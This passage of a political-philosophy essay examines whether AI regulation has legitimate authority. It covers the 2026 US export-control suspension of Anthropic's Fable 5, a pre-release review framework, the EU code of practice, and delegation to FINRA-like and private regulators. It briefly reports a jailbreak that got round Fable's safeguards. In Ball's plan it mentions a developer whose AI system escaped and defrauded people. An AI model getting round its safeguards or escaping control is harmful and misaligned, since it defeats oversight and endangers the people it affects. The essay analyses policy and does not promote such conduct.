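On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign person access, including foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

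According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One was a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreigners from every country. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on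 emerging technology.

Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user gets answers from the model but never receives its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technical information. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

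The two sides described the danger very differently. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards, and that this could make a cyberweapon work. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly".

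Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

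Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 people in cybersecurity signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response did not seem to match what the report described (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But she had received the report from Anthropic, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman add that, in one case, the jailbroken model had generated code as well as finding flaws. When Commerce issued its order, it published no evidence that would let outsiders check its judgement.

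### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for them (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide by 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, and most users were without Fable for about 19.

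In return, Anthropic promised to detect and address security problems proactively, according to DW. Thomas and colleagues write that the company also agreed to report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Whether Anthropic gave those promises freely depends largely on who was right about the jailbreak. If Fable could really help foreign spies build a working cyberweapon, Commerce was like the inspector faced with a dirty kitchen. It could have kept foreign access closed without anyone's consent, and Anthropic's promises got access reopened sooner. If the flaw was minor and rival models shared it, Anthropic was already entitled to sell its models, and the government was demanding promises in return for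 something it had taken. The promise about future models is harder to defend in either case, because a flaw in Fable is a poor reason to withhold Fable until its maker agrees to cooperate on models that don't yet exist.

### The argument that this is a licence in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, after further work with officials.

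Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had already argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Adam Conner makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He thinks that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He regards the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

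The White House rejects this description. After reports that it had given GPT-5.6 the "green light", an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official added that all testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

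In a narrow sense the official is right, because no general rule forbids a developer to release a model without permission. Anthropic's case is also weaker evidence than critics suggest. The company had cooperated with government testers before the release, and it could not have refused to join the framework, which did not exist yet. Commerce acted over a particular flaw in a model already on sale. An Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on its own release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment may not explain everything OpenAI did.

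The best evidence for Conner's side came from a congressional hearing in July, where a congressman asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

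Kessler's remark can be read as a warning or as a threat. He may have meant that Commerce would restrict any model it found dangerous, whether or not the developer had volunteered it for review. That would be a warning, because Commerce would be claiming only a power to stop serious harm. But he tied the tools to leaving the pathway, so a developer could reasonably take him to mean that Commerce would restrict a model because its maker had stayed out. For a developer whose model is safe, that is a threat. Drivers who believe the police will seize any car without a certain badge will get the badge, even if it is legally optional.

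If a model is likely to be dangerous, the developer's refusal to let anyone test it could be a good reason to hold it back until someone does. A private safety institute could hold it back for the same reason. But the state would then be justifying its action by the danger, and would not need to claim that the developer agreed.

### An agreement with unpublished terms

Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House said it would not publish the text, which was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

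*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some of the framework's leaked contents. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, a developer would limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This exemption is hard to reconcile with a justification based on danger, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. However, the best open models have been less capable than the best closed ones.

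The companies that attended at least knew what they were agreeing to. But they agreed two months after the shutdown and a few weeks after Kessler's remark, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have joined without fear of export controls. The same doubt applies to the September accord, whose signatories also knew what had happened to Fable.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other things. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety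 and security.

The Act still applied to Meta after it refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories and non-signatories alike face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act.

The code therefore clearly illustrates the first half of the circularity argument. If the EU has the moral authority to impose the Act's duties, companies sign the code freely, but that authority doesn't come from their signatures. Nor can companies give the EU authority it lacks by signing to avoid the Act's fines. What they mostly gain by signing is knowing in some detail what the Commission will accept.

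The Commission has said that companies that haven't signed the code may receive more requests for information. This is reasonable as long as the Commission asks because it knows less about those companies. If it sent Meta hundreds of pointless questions to wear the company down, the questions would be a penalty for refusing to sign, and the code would be less voluntary than it is said to be.

### Conditions on government contracts

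A government that buys AI models is a customer and can refuse to buy. If the translation company rejects the army's terms, it loses a sale that it was never entitled to. Contract conditions are therefore normally offers, and a developer that accepts them is bound by them. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality. A developer that sells on those terms has consented to something close to the example law's content provision, but only for the models it sells to the government.

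Conditions are harder to defend when they reach beyond what the government is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. The court was interpreting the First Amendment, but the moral baseline supports a similar distinction. If companies are entitled to compete for public contracts without giving up unrelated freedoms, a ministry that excludes a developer because of the political slant of the chatbot it offers to the public takes away something the developer was owed.

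A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how an offer can turn into a threat. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have simply bought from someone else, leaving Anthropic in the same position as any seller that loses a contract. But in February 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products endanger military systems. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic contested it in court. If Anthropic's products posed no such risk, the designation left the company worse off than its baseline, which was to lose only the contract.

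The threat of sanctions affects whether other companies' agreements count as consent. Mondaq reports that the government has proposed terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys however it likes. A developer that accepts these terms to win business has consented, but one that accepts because it expects to be blacklisted if it refuses has not, at least if blacklisting would ruin it by driving away its other customers.

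### A checklist for agreements with a state

Four questions help to show whether a developer's agreement was free:

1. *What happens to a developer that refuses?* Look for losses beyond the benefit on offer, including informal ones such as slower approvals.
2. *By what right does the state impose that loss?* A valid law is a start, but the state also needs a moral right that does not depend on the agreement.
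3. *Has the state published its criteria?* Without them, a developer can't tell a warning about a dangerous model from a punishment for staying out.
4. *What appeal is there?* A quick and independent appeal gives the developer a reasonable alternative to signing, which Wertheimer's account makes important.

A government can publish its criteria even if it keeps its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives the example of encryption export rules, under which the government for decades published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified. She also suggests that a model should be free for release when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. In a letter of 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to provide its standards,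 legal authority and appeal process, and to explain how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

| Question | EU code of practice | US pre-release review | Ordinary government contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a refuser? | It must prove compliance another way | Nothing under the order; possibly export controls | It loses the sale |
| By what legal right? | The AI Act | Disputed use of export law | The buyer's freedom to choose |
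| Are the criteria public? | Yes | No | Usually, in the tender |
| What appeal is there? | EU courts can review fines | No published process | A losing bidder can usually protest |

Appeals are a particular weakness of the American arrangement. The executive order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to the 30 days. The 2018 export-control law also exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves a developer with fewer grounds for a challenge. (Whether the executive may build such a system at all without a new statute is a question about democratic lawmaking.)

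The administration could publish the framework's thresholds and promise that Commerce will never restrict a model merely because its developer declined the review. Submitting a model would then be much closer to voluntary, and the administration would keep all its power to stop dangerous models. If a developer still chose to submit, the developer's consent would be worth relying on.

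## What developers and citizens can delegate to a regulator

Even a freely made agreement binds only the developer who makes it. Delegation could give a regulator authority over developers who have not agreed, because people who are not developers might appoint the regulator to act for them against a company that is.

Consent lets someone do to you what would otherwise wrong you, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Delegation lets someone use a right you already have. The patient delegates if she signs a power of attorney so that her daughter can decide about operations for her. A delegated right can also be used against people who agreed to nothing. A guard hired by a farmer may turn trespassers off the land, even though they had no part in hiring him.

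If an AI agency enforces a rule on citizens' behalf, it doesn't need the translation company's agreement. But the citizens can delegate the right to enforce that rule only if they had it themselves.

### Nobody can transfer more than they have

In section 135 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a legislature has only the joint power of the people who set it up, because "no body can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". He concludes that since nobody has arbitrary power over their own life or anyone else's, no legislature can get that power from them.

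Locke thought that people without a government have two powers. They can do whatever they think fit to preserve themselves and others, within the limits of natural law, and they can punish anyone who breaks that law. When they join a society, they give up the first power as far as the society's preservation requires, and the second completely.

Nozick applied the same rule to protective associations, firms that people pay to defend them. In his view, an association's legitimate powers are the sum of the rights its clients transfer to it, and forming a group creates no new rights. He concluded that a state is legitimate only if it confines itself to protecting life, liberty, property and contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains.

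A transferred right keeps its limits, so if a farmer may not shoot trespassers, neither may the guard he hires. In Locke's example, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny. The sergeant's power is for preserving the army, and taking the soldier's money doesn't serve that purpose. Similarly, a safety agency might be entitled to stop a $100 million training run but not to take $100 from the developer for a research fund.

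### The rights that people actually have

People whom a model might kill may defend themselves, and may ask someone else to do it for them. This seems to support the testing provision at once, but the arithmetic causes trouble. In the earlier screening example, an unexamined run carried 400 expected deaths. Spread evenly over the world's eight billion people, that gives each person a chance of dying of

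400 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 20 million.

No one may stop a neighbour from driving to work over such a small risk. If each person's right of self-defence is too weak to justify delaying the training run, then by Locke's rule eight billion people together can't give an agency the right to delay it.

The solution is that people may also defend others, and the agency needs this right. Someone who acts for everybody in danger can count all 400 deaths. Delegation then adds less than it first seemed to, because a private safety institute already has the same right without anyone delegating it. Delegation mainly adds order, since a developer doesn't have to let in a dozen self-appointed inspectors if citizens leave the testing to one agency.

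According to Libertarianism.org's discussion of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Rothbard objected that a protective agency can gain a monopoly in its territory only by suppressing honest competitors, which violates their rights. The agency's clients can promise not to inspect anyone's models themselves, but they can't make that promise for a rival institute that never signed up.

Locke's power to punish covers only breaches of natural law, which are roughly moral wrongs. It therefore doesn't justify fining the translation company if the company had carefully established that its model was harmless, because training the model would then not have been a moral wrong. Many philosophers also doubt that private people have any right to punish.

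A developer controls its own training runs, so it can give a regulator the power to start, delay or cancel them. This delegation can support any rule for that developer, including a badly set threshold or a demand for political neutrality, but it covers only what the developer controls. A developer that rents its chips can delegate only what its lease allows, and no developer can delegate its engineers' right to resign. The developer can also normally take back the power it has delegated.

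Data-centre owners could achieve much of what a licensing agency does by using their right to refuse to rent out their chips. Suppose the owners of nearly all large data centres let one standards body decide whom they rent to. The translation company could then hardly train a large model without the body's approval, although it had agreed to nothing. But competition law might forbid the arrangement, and a developer with its own chips could ignore the body. The body also could not fine anyone, because the owners' right to refuse customers does not include a right to penalise them for going elsewhere.

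Users can delegate too. Some gamblers add themselves to a list of people casinos must turn away, and a chatbot user could authorise a regulator to close his account if he uses it all night. His consent gives the regulator no power over other adults' accounts.

| Right | Who has it | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| To defend oneself and others | Everyone | Require tests and hold back dangerous models |
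| To control a training run | The developer | Impose any rule on that developer |
| To refuse to rent out chips | Data-centre owners | Keep those chips from unapproved developers |
| To claim compensation for an injury | The injured person | Sue or settle for that person |
| To close an account | The user | Close it when the user's own conditions are met |
| To stop, tax or set the content of someone else's harmless model | Nobody | Nothing |

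The rights in the last row don't come into existence when enough people want them. If one citizen may take $0 from the translation company for public research, a million citizens may take

1,000,000 × $0 = $0.

The number of people harmed matters when each has a small claim. If a company leaked a million customers' data and owed each of them $3, an agency acting for them could collect $3 million, even though hardly any of them would have bothered to sue.

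### Locke's majority

Locke thought his rule still allowed taxation. He accepted that governments cost money and that everyone they protect should pay a share, but only with their own consent, by which he meant the consent of the majority or its representatives. This looks like a trick, since a person in the minority refused.

He argues that every member first agrees to form a community, which must then act as one body and can do so only if the majority decides for everyone. If members could ignore any vote they lost, the agreement would leave them as free as they were before they made it. They also could not insist on unanimity, because people disagree, and illness and business keep many away from the assembly.

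This is convincing for a real association. If 100 developers agree to settle their common affairs by vote, and 60 of them vote for a levy, the other 40 owe the money because they gave the majority that power. But a 101st developer that never joined owes nothing, even if the vote was unanimous.

The argument therefore depends on the first step, which the translation company never took. Treating a company's office address or its use of the roads as tacit consent raises the same difficulties here as before. Locke also says that people who unite give the majority the power needed for the purposes for which they unite. Even a company that had joined a community for its members' safety could question whether that power includes control over its chatbot's politics.

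### Rights that only a group can have

A university can award a degree, though no professor can award one alone. Many people also think a nation has a right to govern itself that no single citizen has. If so, Nozick was wrong to say that groups have no rights beyond those of their members, and an agency might act on a right that belongs only to the group.

The university is a poor model for an AI agency because it forces nobody to recognise its degrees, which matter because employers and other universities choose to accept them. Joseph Raz offered a more promising account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a group has a right when its members' interests are together strong enough to put others under a duty, though no single member's interest would be. One citizen's interest in a fair political debate is probably too weak to justify dictating what a company's chatbot may tell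 people, but the combined interests of 50 million citizens might be strong enough, especially if most of them get their news from that chatbot.

This is a serious argument for some version of the content provision. Its weakness is that slight interests, added together, could justify almost anything. If fifty million people mildly dislike a small religion, their combined dislike is large, but it doesn't entitle them to suppress that religion. A defender of the content provision has to explain why an interest in fair debate counts and an interest in not being annoyed does not, and then show that the agency acts for the group. Even if that defense succeeds, the agency's authority would not come from delegation, because citizens can't have transferred a right that none of them had.

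### The Kantian reply

Followers of Kant reject the idea that public powers started out as private ones. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), the best-known recent version of this view, Arthur Ripstein argues that private people cannot settle each other's rights, because anyone who tried would subject the others to his own choice. A public official who acts within the law acts for everyone, and so can do what no private person could have authorised.

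The size threshold for a permit shows why this view is attractive. The evidence may show that very large training runs are dangerous and small ones are not, but any line drawn in the wide range between them would be partly arbitrary. Someone must draw the line before developers can know what the rule is. If a private institute draws it and sends guards to enforce it, the translation company is subject to the institute's preferences. No citizen had the power to draw the line, so no citizen could have transferred it, just as no motorist ever had the right to decide which side of the road everyone drives on.

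The Kantian view is persuasive about questions that somebody must settle for everyone, and it casts some doubt on Huemer's comparison between a state and a private institute. It gives less support to the rule that domestic users come first, because that rule isn't needed to fill a gap in common rules. It also relies on a duty to live under common institutions, which needs its own defence. If only a public body may settle such questions, an industry body that developers fund and run is a particularly bad candidate.

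### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He wants the new body to have independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on its board, and expects the industry to provide most of its funding.

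The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Less capable models would be exempt. Hassabis says the rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

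The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the proposal's supporters and reports favorable comments from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks. That month the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

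Delegation explains the voluntary stage well. When Google submits a model to the body, it delegates some of its control over the release. It could go further and give the body a veto. If several developers did the same, the body could slow them all down together, and its power over each developer would come from that developer.

Delegation by developers can't explain all of the body's power once passing the tests becomes compulsory. Google can hand over its right to decide when to release Gemini, but it has no right to decide when the translation company releases anything. Microsoft and OpenAI have no such right either, so even if they join, the body's power over a company outside the scheme must come from somewhere else.

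Part of the body's authority could come from the people at risk. If a model may help its users make a virus, the body can block it on their behalf, whether or not its maker joined. But Hassabis also wants the assessment to check for good practices, such as putting digital watermarks in AI-generated images. Watermarks can help expose fraud, so checking for them can prevent some harm. Still, a model that draws only engineering diagrams could fail the assessment for lack of a watermark without endangering anyone, so there would be no one at risk who could have delegated a right to block it.

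The rest of the power would have to come from Congress, and then the developers' membership no longer matters to the argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. His plan and Hassabis's may differ greatly in how well they would work, but both rely on Congress for authority over outsiders.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker who dislikes its rules can leave only by changing profession. Membership is therefore more like holding a licence than joining a club. *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, discusses whether FINRA's private status and voluntary membership can justify its powers of enforcement.

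### Ball's certificates and the claims of the injured

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private regulators to compete for developers' business. Joining one would be optional. A developer that joined would have to meet the regulator's standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people injured by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer for damages.

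The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose system escaped and defrauded people. The private regulator could withdraw it from a developer that broke the rules. The commission could also revoke the regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator had certified would then lose its protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

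A developer that does not join Ball's plan keeps its present legal position, so the plan needs little more than developers' agreement to justify applying it to them. It is harder to justify to people who are not developers. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. Today she could try to show that the developer had been careless, but under the plan she would have to show something much worse than carelessness. She could still sue the criminal, but that would help her only if he were found and had money.

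The developer and the private regulator both agreed to this arrangement, but their agreement can't waive an outsider's claim. Her fellow citizens couldn't waive it for her either, since each could waive only their own. Ball traces the private regulators' authority to the government instead, calling the government commission "the source of all authority" they have. The legislature would take her claim away by statute, and it would need some authority other than delegation to do so.

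Ball's best answer is that the victim of a crime committed with AI never had much of a claim against the developer. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster used the telephone, and Ball thinks AI will be just as basic to everything people do. But if this is right, a developer without a certificate should be safe from the victim's lawsuit too, because it is no more to blame for its customers' crimes. Protection from lawsuits can reward certification only if developers would otherwise owe something to at least some victims.

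He could reply that they owe it only when they have been careless, and that a certificate shows they were careful. That is reasonable when the private regulator has done its job, but when it has overlooked ordinary carelessness, the patient loses a valid claim.

Two changes would treat the patient better. Ball mentions the first, which is for courts to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He warns that some developers might then not bother to join. The second is to pay victims from a fund. Ball reports that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, which largely replaces lawsuits. Under Ball's full protection, they would get nothing from the developer. A legislature that replaced the patient's lawsuit with a reliable payment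 would have a much stronger case for overriding her right to sue.

### When a state delegates to a private body

A state can also delegate work to a private organisation. An agency could pay a private laboratory to test models, provided that the agency decides what to do about the results. Similarly, an accountant may use an assistant and check the assistant's work, but a client who hires an accountant has not agreed to be represented by whomever the accountant picks. Locke thought the same about legislatures, whose power is "to make laws, and not to make legislators".

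American courts similarly distinguish between private groups that hold regulatory power themselves and those that work under a government body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners fix working hours for the whole industry. Most of the opinion was about the limits of Congress's power over interstate commerce, but the court also objected that the law gave some businesses power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because the boards worked under a government commission that approved or changed those prices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court applied this reasoning to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much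 telecommunications firms must pay, but the court found that the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

The current dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020, Congress recognised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC. After a court objected, Congress let the FTC change the authority's rules. But the rules remain binding until the FTC changes them, as the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out.

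Courts disagree about whether this is enough. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in December 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers, which include issuing subpoenas, conducting searches and imposing fines. According to SCOTUSblog, the Fifth Circuit had reasoned in 2024 that the authority does not work under the FTC when it enforces the law. Foretek (2026) writes in *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement* that *Consumers' Research* did not change the court's mind. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled when Mondaq's update appeared, and three states had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision.

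FINRA has survived legal challenge so far. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued that a private body could not have such power. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington ruled only that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that the dissenting judge would have gone further, because FINRA investigates, prosecutes and first judges its cases without the SEC's control. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that later challenges are still possible.

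An American AI body would face the least legal risk if it only tested models and advised, while a government agency decided which releases to block. A body that imposed its own fines would face more, at least in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. Congress would probably also have to pass a law authorizing an agency to delegate to such a body. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies, and Congress gave it that power to supervise the securities business.

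These cases decide who may use the government's power and assume that the government has it. Morally, whether the government has that power is the earlier question. If the state has no right to collect the levy, it can't give that right to a private body, however closely it supervises that body.

### Warning signs

A regulator funded by the companies it oversees may end up serving them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to credit-rating agencies taking money from the companies they rated, which undermined public trust in 2008. FINRA tries to avoid this conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that those members' own interests can shift over time. There is some evidence that FINRA is lenient with its members. Kahn reports that in the first year after it gained the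 power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that deserved the label.

A regulator can still be independent if industry funds it, just as restaurants can pay for hygiene inspections without choosing the inspector. Its independence depends more on whether the firms can appoint its board, cut its budget or move to a competitor when they dislike a decision. Nguyen and colleagues suggest funding the safety standards entirely from outside the industry and letting developers pay for shared testing equipment.

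Another bad sign is that nobody can take the delegated power back. A developer that delegated control over its releases should be able to leave after fair notice, and the public should be able to dismiss a regulator that acts in its name. A legal power to revoke may still be useless. If one of Ball's private regulators certified all the largest developers, revoking its licence would remove legal protection from most of the industry at once, so a commission might not dare to do it. Powers to fine the regulator or replace its managers would be easier to use.

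Delegation most clearly fails to justify a regulator's rules when they bind non-members, whether domestic or foreign. TechCentral points out that nothing in Hassabis's plan gives South Africa a say in a body that could decide which models reach its market. If the body held back a model that could help people make a virus, it could defend the decision to South Africans because it would be protecting them too. But if it held back a harmless model for lacking a watermark, a Johannesburg hospital that wanted the model could fairly ask who had given the body that right.

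## Authority from fairness and from duties to others

If AI developers have duties that don't depend on their consent, a state might enforce a rule against them without showing that they agreed to it or that anyone delegated the right to enforce it. Such a duty can arise from someone else's need. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pool must pull her out, even if he never promised to and nobody appointed him. A duty can also arise from receiving a benefit, so a man who drinks from a well that his neighbours dug owes them a share of the work.

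### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict them all, those who have kept the rules have "a right to a similar submission" from those who benefited. Rawls adopted the principle in the 1960s. On the usual reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the enterprise must be reasonably just, and a free rider acts wrongly even if the enterprise survives without his contribution. Fair play could therefore support applying a rule to a developer who endangers nobody. But the developer would owe compliance to the other participants, not to the agency that enforces the rule.

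Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each of the 365 local adults a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have heard the programmes for 138 days, and sometimes enjoyed them, when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up the day, because otherwise people could place you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for.

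Simmons says this case differs from the well because accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving it. The man accepts the water by walking to the well, whereas you merely receive the music, which reaches you unless you go to great trouble to avoid it. Simmons allows that people can accept even a benefit that reaches everyone, if they think it is worth what they must give in return and know that other people's cooperation produced it. He doubts that many citizens see public services this way, since most think they bought them from the government with their taxes.

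A developer accepts a benefit when it runs its rivals' safety tests on its own model, but merely receives one when its sales rise because its rivals' testing has made the public trust AI more.

### A shared testing facility

In a hypothetical example, five developers can share a testing facility that costs $100 million a year and is worth $30 million a year to each of them. If all five split the cost equally, each pays $20 million and gains a net $10 million. Then one refuses to pay, and the other four decide to run the facility anyway.

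| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $20 million | $10 million | – |
| Four | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Three | $33.3 million | –$3.3 million | $30 million |

If one party refuses to pay, the total gain is still $50 million, but $20 million of it shifts from the four payers to the refuser. If a second party refuses, the remaining three would be better off closing the facility.

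Whether the state may make the refuser pay depends partly on how the refuser gets its $30 million. If the facility tests only the models that developers bring to it, the others can turn the refuser away, and nobody needs to use force. If the refuser has its models tested and then ignores the bill, it owes the money like any other customer. The difficult case is when the refuser benefits without using the facility, for example because the facility finds and fixes flaws in software that all five developers use.

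If the refuser admits that the repairs are worth far more than $20 million to it and hopes the others will keep paying, it comes close to meeting even Simmons's conditions. The other four then have a fair claim against it, which the state could enforce as courts enforce debts. But the agency would have to give each of them $5 million back. It could not spend the money on unrelated research, because the money is owed to them.

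The answer changes if the refuser never wanted the facility. Suppose the refuser is the translation company, which has a narrow model and gains only $8 million from the repairs. A $20 million charge would leave the company $12 million worse off than if nobody had built the facility. The other four can run the facility profitably without it. At most, fairness might require the company to pay in proportion to its benefit, which would be $6.25 million.

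A company that refuses might also gain the full $30 million but prefer to spend its money on something else, much as Nozick's listener enjoys the music but would rather keep his day. The size of the gain doesn't settle this case, because a company is free to decline most profitable ventures. The others need to show that this benefit is unusually important.

### Goods that everyone can be presumed to want

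*Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko, 2020) defends a version of fair play in which people can be obliged to contribute to a scheme without having accepted its benefits. The benefits must be worth the effort and indispensable for a satisfactory life, and both benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed. National defence is indispensable, unlike the entertainment in Nozick's example, so we can presume that people would pay for it if they had to. Klosko stresses that their obligation comes from having received protection that other people worked to provide, not from this hypothetical choice.

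Protection against an epidemic designed with AI is presumably indispensable too. A company doesn't have a life to make satisfactory, but it needs public order and healthy staff to do business in a country. So a levy could meet this condition if it funds research on detecting artificial viruses, but not if it funds research on Roman pottery.

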